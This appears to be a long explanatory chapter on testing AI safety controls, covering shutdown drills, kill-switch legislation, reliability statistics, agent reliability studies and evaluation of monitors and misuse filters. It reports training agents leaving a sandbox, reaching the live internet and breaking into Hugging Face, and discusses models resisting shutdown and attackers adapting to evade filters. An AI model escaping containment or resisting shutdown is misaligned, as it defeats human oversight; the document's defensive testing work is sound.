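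The time to full stop runs until the last copy halts, and testers need evidence of this from outside the agent. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The gateway's log and the bank's records are better evidence. Testers should also count the actions that took effect after the shutdown order, since a copy that sits idle for three minutes does less harm than one that sends 60 payments.

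Some drills should begin at inconvenient times, such as halfway through a batch or at night when the person who usually handles the switch is on leave. At least one should begin with the main network down. When a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet in October 2021, the outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers needed to fix it. A shutdown control that staff can reach only through the system they are trying to stop could fail in the same way. The test copies should also include a simple script that ignores every request to stop, because the company can't count on the agent to obey.

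The drill should continue through recovery, until staff have checked every payment and record. If a stop holds up a day's 400 invoices and staff can check 50 an hour, clearing them will take eight hours. A manager who knows this may hesitate to order a stop, so shortening recovery could make managers quicker to order one.

The switch needs protection, because anyone who controls it can stop the company from paying its suppliers. Requiring two people to approve a stop would make misuse harder but would also delay a genuine emergency stop. For payments, it makes more sense to let any one of several trained people order a stop and require two to lift it, after checks on the cause. A malicious stop would then delay payments but lose the company no money. In a hospital, where a false stop could hurt someone, the order should switch the system to its fallback. Testers need to confirm that authorized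 people can always order a stop and that nobody else can.

Even a run of clean drills is limited evidence, for the same statistical reasons that apply to other tests of rare failures.

### From Senate Bill 1047 to the California report

American lawmakers have been trying since 2024 to require that developers be able to shut down frontier models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant halting the model's training and stopping every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill set no specific time limit for "promptly".

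The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 avoided the subject of emergency shutdown in their 2025 report. Scott Singer told TIME that the report steered clear of the bill's more divisive provisions (TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*).

The idea returned in July 2026, when a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill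 covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model, and that defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's concern that an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and to software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected because it could delay action. A threshold like the House bill's would address much of Paul's concern about scope, since few makers of prescription software earn $500 million a year from a frontier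 model.

Newsom's order, issued two days later, didn't require anyone to install a shutdown mechanism, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The California report that followed goes further than SB 1047 because it would require evidence that the shutdown works. Each large developer would need a tested plan, checked by an independent verifier. According to Wiblin, developers would have to test for possible causes of failure, including resistance by the model, copies of it elsewhere and outsiders gaining access to the controls.

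The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the plans would involve cloud providers, whose computers run many of the models. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, and independent bodies would repeat the tests periodically.

The developer would be responsible for acting first. If it couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger, the state could order a stop, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once and remain in force during judicial review, though the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency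 Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

These conditions are stricter than a general power to act in an emergency, but "compelling evidence" still needs a definition. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the questions of what evidence would trigger a stop and whether anyone has the authority to act on it. Officials could, for example, rehearse a trigger in which an agent operates outside its authorised network and its developer cannot account for every copy within an hour.

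Wiblin expects developers to challenge such a law on grounds of free speech, due process and California's authority beyond its borders. Timing is another difficulty. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

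Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the person overseeing a system a "stop" button or similar procedure to interrupt it. This requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The system must be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", so a hospital system that stopped instantly and left patients in danger would fail the requirement. However, Article 14 is about a single system in use, and the person pressing the button may have no authority over other copies of the same model.

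### The Fable 5 suspension and the case against shutdown powers

The US government has already ordered a shutdown without any of these laws. In the summer of 2026, it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, for nineteen days. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and Congress did not write them as an emergency power over AI. The government did not need its own way to turn the models off because Anthropic controlled access to them.

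The suspension shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could stop a misbehaving model within minutes. Anthropic had to close a service to its customers, whereas in an emergency shutdown, a developer might have to find every running agent and deal with the actions those agents had already sent.

The effect on customers is the best-documented part of the case. De Mooy notes that customers had no warning and no defined way to get the models back. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports similar worries about the House bill. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes might have to go back to having its existing doctors read them in full.

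Lawmakers can reduce this harm by allowing measures short of a full shutdown. The House bill includes throttling, and the California report treats full shutdown as a last resort. If the danger comes from agents that take actions, an order might disable those agents but let the model continue to answer questions. Customers can also prepare by running drills in which the model is unavailable for a day. A second supplier would help with a short outage, but it might not have enough computing capacity if thousands of other customers switched to it at once.

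Officials could also abuse the power, for instance by threatening to shut down a company that had criticised them. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the switch with the developer, but a developer may be reluctant to stop a model that brings in most of its revenue. California's approach seems better. It requires a stated trigger and the mildest effective measure, and it lets a court suspend the order. A wrongful order could still do damage before a judge suspended it.

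The Fable 5 suspension showed that the government can act without a shutdown law. Officials used an export-control power with fewer safeguards than California proposes, since the main US export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A shutdown law with published criteria could therefore protect developers better than current law does, provided it also limited the use of other powers for the same purpose.

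There is no good technical way to shut down every copy of a model once its developer has released its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and no order to the developer will stop it. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. According to Al Bayan, the California report also acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models on independent servers. Orders to cloud providers could help with the largest models, which need data-centre equipment, but not with one that runs on an office computer in another country.

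Shutdown is still useful for models that developers keep on their own systems, which include many of the most capable, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a hosted model can withdraw it the same day, so developers can reasonably release a hosted model on weaker evidence of safety than one whose weights they intend to publish.

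## How many tests show that a control is reliable

A clean test record usually proves less than people expect, and the payment company can calculate how much. Suppose it has run 30 emergency shutdown drills and the agent halted in time in every one. A shutdown that failed one time in twenty would still have about a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30 drills.

### What a clean run proves

Let *p* be the probability that a control fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which it reaches 5 per cent:

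(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. For 30 drills the bound is 9.5 per cent, so the drills can't rule out a shutdown that fails nearly one time in ten.

The company's payment controls pass if together they miss at most 1 in 1,000 harmful instructions. Testers need 2,995 trials without a miss to support the claim that the controls meet this limit. If they see a miss, they need more trials to support the same claim.

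| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A strict test can also fail a good control. If the payment controls really missed 1 in 2,000, twice as good as the pass mark, they would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss. At 1 in 10,000 the chance rises to 74 per cent, or to 92 per cent if the company plans for about 4,740 trials and permits one miss. A company therefore needs controls several times better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

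Testers should fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand. A control that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the clean test by luck. If the company kept repeating the test, such a control would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A test report should therefore list every attempt. After a genuine repair, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different version.

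Testing each control against its own share of the target saves few trials, because the register check has to be tested on false invoices that have already got past the AI monitor. The monitor is allowed to miss 1 in 100 harmful instructions, which takes 299 clean trials to show. The register check is allowed to miss 1 in 10 of those that remain, which takes 29. But if the monitor misses 1 in 100, testers will need about 2,900 false invoices to find those 29, so they might as well test the two controls together.

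The company needs far fewer trials if it creates the dangerous condition itself. One harmful payment in ten years, at 100,000 payments a year, is a rate of one in a million. Testing that rate directly with ordinary invoices would take 3 million trials without a harmful payment, or 30 years of the company's business. Instead, the company can measure how often the agent issues a harmful instruction, then use about 3,000 false invoices to measure how often the controls miss one. This works only if the false invoices resemble real ones.

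Shutdown drills are harder to repeat in large numbers. At one a week, 299 drills would take nearly six years. The company can run thousands of scripted stops in a test copy of the system and save the drills for testing what depends on people, such as whether anyone answers the alarm at night.

### Why extreme reliability is out of reach

Aviation sets much harder targets, and has required a failure probability below one in a billion per hour for some safety-critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of failure-free running, which is about 342,000 years on one test rig or 342 years on a thousand identical rigs.

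In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered two ways to avoid the impractical amount of testing needed to show that such software is reliable enough. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove faults, but they showed that this also needs far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on the output. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and no feasible experiment can show that they do so at the required level.

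Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If an assessor has no other evidence, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of about

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

of running for another *s* hours without failing. When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A year without a failure gives even odds of another such year, which is far from one failure in a billion hours. In a look back at the paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that the one-in-a-billion requirements prompted them to write it.

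Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

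One alternative is to measure injuries, which are more common than deaths. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, the same fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or for about two months, to show that it injured people no more often than human drivers. This is useful evidence about deaths if the same faults cause both, but some faults that cause fatal crashes may rarely cause minor ones.

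A second reply is that many controls don't need such extreme targets. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest", and 1 in 1,000 is modest by aviation's standards. The payment company can test its controls in a few days. A developer trying to show that a frontier model would cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses would face the problem Butler and Finelli describe. Formal standards haven't resolved this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but its guidance recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

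### Adding evidence from before the tests

Assessors usually know something about a control before testing it. They may have read its code or seen a similar version work for years. Researchers at City, University of London, including Littlewood and Strigini, have developed ways to combine such evidence with test results without overstating the evidence. In one method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else.

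Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the tests, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Let *b* be the pass mark. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a good control fails at exactly ε and a bad one fails only just more often than *b*, which makes the bad one as hard as possible to detect. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the control meets the pass mark is at least

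θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the pass mark is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 90 per cent confident before testing that the true rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. The assessor then needs 830 clean trials to be 95 per cent confident that the control meets the pass mark. If the prior confidence is 80 per cent, the number rises to about 1,730. At 50 per cent it is about 3,270, which is more than the 2,995 trials in the table, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number of trials needed under such cautious assumptions.

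The result depends heavily on θ. For the register check, an assessor could defend a high figure because the program is short and reviewers can read all of it. A figure of 90 per cent would be hard to justify for an AI monitor that nobody can inspect in the same way. An optimistic guess would let the company run over 2,000 fewer trials, so the assessor should have to publish the figure and the reasons for it before testing starts.

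### Trials that repeat one another

The arithmetic so far counts independent trials, and testers often have fewer of those than they think. Suppose they write 300 false-invoice scenarios and produce ten variants of each by changing the layout, the supplier's name and the amount. They now have 3,000 invoices, but a monitor that catches one variant will probably catch the other nine. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the formula

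effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of variants in each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If the monitor misses none of them, the bound is about 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 1,000.

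The formula is only approximate for such rare failures. A test with no failures also can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. Testers have to estimate ρ from earlier trials in which some invoices got through, or assume that it is 1 and count only the 300 scenarios.

How much testers learn from running the same invoice several times depends on whether the monitor's misses are random. Imagine two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of false invoices. Monitor A misses the same 10 per cent every time, while Monitor B has a one-in-ten chance of missing any false invoice on each run. If testers run 300 false invoices once, their estimate of either miss rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Running each invoice ten times reduces the standard error for B to about half a point but leaves it unchanged for A. Similarly, running A three times on each payment would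 not catch any more false invoices, but running B three times and blocking the payment if any run raised an alarm would reduce its misses to 1 in 1,000, though it would also raise more false alarms.

NIST has published guidance on separating these two kinds of variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The payment company needs to know generalized accuracy, because next year's invoices won't be the ones in the test set. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy, since a different selection of questions could have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark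 without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation lies between questions or within them. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes how they applied it to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of questions. The models answered each question about tables of data fairly consistently, with the differences lying more between questions, but they were less consistent when they repeated questions about logical fallacies. The average alone would not have shown this difference.

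The technique often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. The payment company should spend most of its budget on new invoices and repeat a sample of them to see how much the results vary.

### Controls that fail together

Two controls that each miss 1 in 32 harmful instructions will together miss 1 in 1,024 if they fail independently. This would almost exactly meet the company's target. Engineers often test how much the result depends on independence with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each control's failures has a shared cause that disables both controls at once, and that the rest are independent. If each control misses a fraction *p*, the fraction that gets past both is

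β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

If a tenth of each control's failures share a cause, the chance that both controls miss a harmful payment is 0.1 ÷ 32 + (0.9 ÷ 32)², or about 1 in 255. The company would miss four times as many harmful payments as it expected, and shared causes would account for about 80 per cent of these misses.

Adding more controls with the same weakness does little good. A third would improve the combined miss rate only to about 1 in 318. Making both original controls three times better, so that each missed 1 in 100, would bring the pair to about 1 in 925, still slightly short of the target. The company would do better to find and remove the shared cause. For example, two AI monitors might both rely on the same program to extract text from scanned invoices. If that program drops a digit, a payment is likely to get past both monitors.

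Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. The researchers ran a million test cases and found 1,255 in which at least two versions failed, far more than independent failures could explain. People working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept that several versions improve somewhat on one, but they note a lack of agreement about how much.

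AI models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar data. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing a monitor from a different developer probably helps, but the company shouldn't multiply the two miss rates until it has tested both on the same false invoices and counted how many get past both.

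That test is feasible at the payment company's scale. If the pair really missed 1 in 255, it would miss about 12 of 2,995 false invoices, so the testers would almost certainly notice.

### Succeeding every time

A company can apply the same arithmetic to the agent's ordinary work. An agent that completes 99 per cent of its tasks sounds dependable. If the failures are independent, its chance of completing 100 tasks in a row is

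0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a day without an error, it must average no more than about one error in 7,800 invoices.

Researchers measure this kind of consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The more familiar pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a capability test because it shows what the agent can do at its best. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that pays invoices, because the company sends each payment once and can't choose the best of several attempts.

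Two agents with the same average can have very different pass^5 scores. Suppose one agent always handles nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fails on the tenth. Its average and its pass^5 are both 90 per cent. Another succeeds nine times in ten on every kind, so its average is also 90 per cent, but its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The company could use the first agent by sending the tenth kind of invoice to staff, but it has no such remedy for the second.

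Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25 per cent of them. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2 per cent, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

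### A study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The study also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors.

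The researchers ran every task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used another language model to judge whether the agent had broken a rule.

Their score for consistency of outcomes uses the share *p* of successful runs on each task:

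consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent's score is its average over all tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages between 0.55 and 0.87. Several agents scored 0.69, roughly what an agent would get if all five runs had the same result on half of its tasks and one run differed from the other four on the rest. An early version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the figures in the preprint are not comparable with these.

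An agent can be consistent without being competent. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7 per cent of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than most of the others, because it usually failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more from run to run.

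Their main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, their combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to handle payments.

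A company can send an agent's doubtful cases to staff and let the agent handle the rest only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but they have improved less at identifying which tasks they will fail. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

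The study has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, uses only one method of connecting models to tools in each, and relies on a language model to judge rule-breaking. Its τ-bench results also come from only 130 ordinary runs per agent. Even if all 130 had been independent and free of serious violations, the upper bound on the rate of such violations would be about 2.3 per cent. The study can therefore compare agents, but it can't show that one meets a target like 1 in 1,000.

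Rabanser and colleagues also use "reliability" differently from engineers. They explain that the engineering definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions, all of which general-purpose agents lack. An agent might reach the right answer in an unsafe way, or encounter websites and tools that nobody anticipated. A company can supply the missing conditions for a narrow job. The payment company has defined what counts as a harmful payment and limited the agent to typed invoices from known suppliers, so it can measure reliability in the engineers' sense.

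NIST may eventually give such measurements more prominence. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that was open for comment until March 2026. In response, the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked the agency to make reliability one of the objectives of an evaluation.

### What time horizons say about reliability

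METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

A model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can differ greatly. In December 2025 METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon of 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 could sometimes complete longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it wasn't more dependable on short ones.

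If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes. The actual estimate is much lower, which suggests that something other than length makes some short tasks difficult for it.

Even an 80 per cent success rate is far too low for unsupervised payments, since it means failing one task in five. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This figure is unreliable, because at such high success rates a few faulty or unusual tasks can determine the result. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon properly would take many more short tasks, checked carefully for errors.

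The 50 per cent horizons are uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizons help track how quickly capabilities grow, but a company choosing a payment agent would learn more from testing candidates on a few thousand of its own invoices.

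### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Two requests may both get a safe answer, although the model would answer one unsafely once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures at a scale they haven't tested. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Claude models.

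Jones and colleagues start with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. The requests with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk. As testers try more requests, the highest probability they find tends to rise in a regular way, and Jones and colleagues extend that pattern to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the payment company estimates, for each of 1,000 test invoices, the probability that it makes the agent send a false payment. The worst 1 in 100 invoices have a probability of at least 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000, and the single worst has a probability of 10⁻², or 1 in 100. Going from the worst in 100 invoices to the worst in 1,000 therefore reduces the exponent, ignoring its minus sign, from 3 to 2, a ratio of two thirds. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in invoices reduces the exponent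 by the same ratio, to about 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 and about 0.89 for the worst of 100,000. Since 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹ is about 0.13, the worst invoice in a year of 100,000 would trigger a false payment about 13 per cent of the time, even though no test invoice did so more than 1 per cent of the time. The real method fits a line to the ten highest values instead of using two.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value; across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted one bell-shaped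 curve to all the results. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model that will misbehave.

A tenfold error would be serious for the payment company, because a control with the same forecast could meet or miss the pass mark by a wide margin. The forecasts also depend on only ten test results, so an unlucky sample can distort them. They have no margins of error, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

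The method has been checked only up to about a thousandfold increase, because generating the billions of requests needed to check it further was too expensive. It also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Fraudsters who learn how an agent behaves will change their invoices, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method against adversaries who adapt.

Cost limits who can use this method. A developer can often calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's internal figures, but a customer who rents the model usually can't see those and has to run each invoice hundreds or thousands of times. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on requests that look harmless. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, proposing a different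 statistical model and devoting more of the testing budget to the hardest cases.

For now, a forecast is more useful for warning of failures than for approving a system for use. If it predicts that one of next year's invoices will probably cause a false payment, the company has good reason to strengthen its controls before that invoice arrives. The company still needs the 2,995 clean trials even if the forecast predicts no false payments.

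## Testing monitors and misuse filters

The payment company relies on its monitor to catch at least 99 in every 100 harmful instructions, more than it asks of any other control. Developers of frontier models similarly rely on misuse filters, which are monitors that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. Both are harder to test than a spending limit because they make judgements, so they can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and because some people will work hard to deceive them.

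### What a monitor does and how to measure it

A monitor takes in a record of what an agent is doing. For the payment agent, this might be the invoice, the matching order and the payment instruction. A monitor built on an AI model usually produces a score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious payments. The company chooses a threshold, and the system blocks or flags every payment that scores above it. A misuse filter does the same with text.

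Testers need four measures. The detection rate is the share of harmful instructions that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless instructions that do so. Delay is the time between a harmful action and the response to it, and availability is the share of time the monitor is working.

Availability is easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful instructions while running but is offline 1 per cent of the time. If payments go out unchecked during outages, it catches 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, of harmful instructions overall, and misses about two a year instead of one. If the gateway holds payments during outages, no extra harmful payments go out, but suppliers wait longer to be paid.

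The delay in responding to a breach includes the time taken to detect it, begin human review and stop the model. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. The payment company can make such delays largely harmless by having the monitor check each queued payment before the bank receives it.

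### One alarm in eleven

Of the agent's 100,000 instructions a year, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. A monitor with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate catches 99 of the harmful instructions and misses one. One miss a year is ten times the company's allowance of one harmful payment in ten years, so the register check has to stop nine in ten of the harmful instructions the monitor misses.

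The monitor also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless instructions, or 999 a year. Staff therefore see 1,098 alarms a year, of which 99, or about one in eleven, are real. Most of the alarms are false because harmless instructions far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

A better agent would make the alarms less informative. If the agent issued only 10 harmful instructions a year, the same monitor would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, which would make alarm fatigue more likely.

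The company can change the balance by moving the threshold. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Alarm threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful instructions missed a year | Alarms per working day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (20) | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1 | about 40 | 1 in 101 |
| Middle (50) | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 4 | 1 in 11 |
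| High (80) | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | fewer than 1 | about 1 in 2 |

At the low threshold, the monitor alone would meet the company's target if staff judged 40 alarms a day correctly. Four a day is more realistic, with the register check backing up the monitor. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every payment would detect 100 per cent of the harmful ones.

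Developers of misuse filters often limit false alarms first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a filter against questions about chemical weapons. The filter could raise the refusal rate on one collection of ordinary conversations by at most half a percentage point. Within that limit and two others, Anthropic chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks. That makes sense for a chatbot with millions of harmless users. But a payment company loses far more from a missed fraud than from a delayed invoice, so it should first set a required detection rate and then check whether its staff can handle the alarms.

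### People who adapt

A detection rate measured on a fixed set of test cases holds only if future cases resemble them. The agent's ordinary mistakes may resemble the test cases for a while, but fraudulent invoices won't, because fraudsters can see which ones get paid and adjust.

A monitor that catches 990 of 1,000 false invoices has a measured detection rate of 99 per cent. If the ten it misses are all of one kind, a fraudster who discovers that kind will send nothing else. The monitor will then miss every invoice the fraudster sends, and its average over the test set will be irrelevant. A fixed test set also contains only tricks that somebody has already thought of, and a developer who improves a filter against the same set for months will end up with a filter fitted to that set.

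Replaying an old incident has the same limitation. OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is a large improvement on what happened at the time, but the designers already knew about this incident, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour in response to a new monitor.

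Fixed test sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter, or for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. To learn how well a filter works against attackers who adapt, testers have to let people attack it, tell them what got through and give them time to try again. The choice of attacks matters even then. AISI warned in a November 2026 case study that the way testers select attacks can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

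### AISI's procedure for evaluating safeguards

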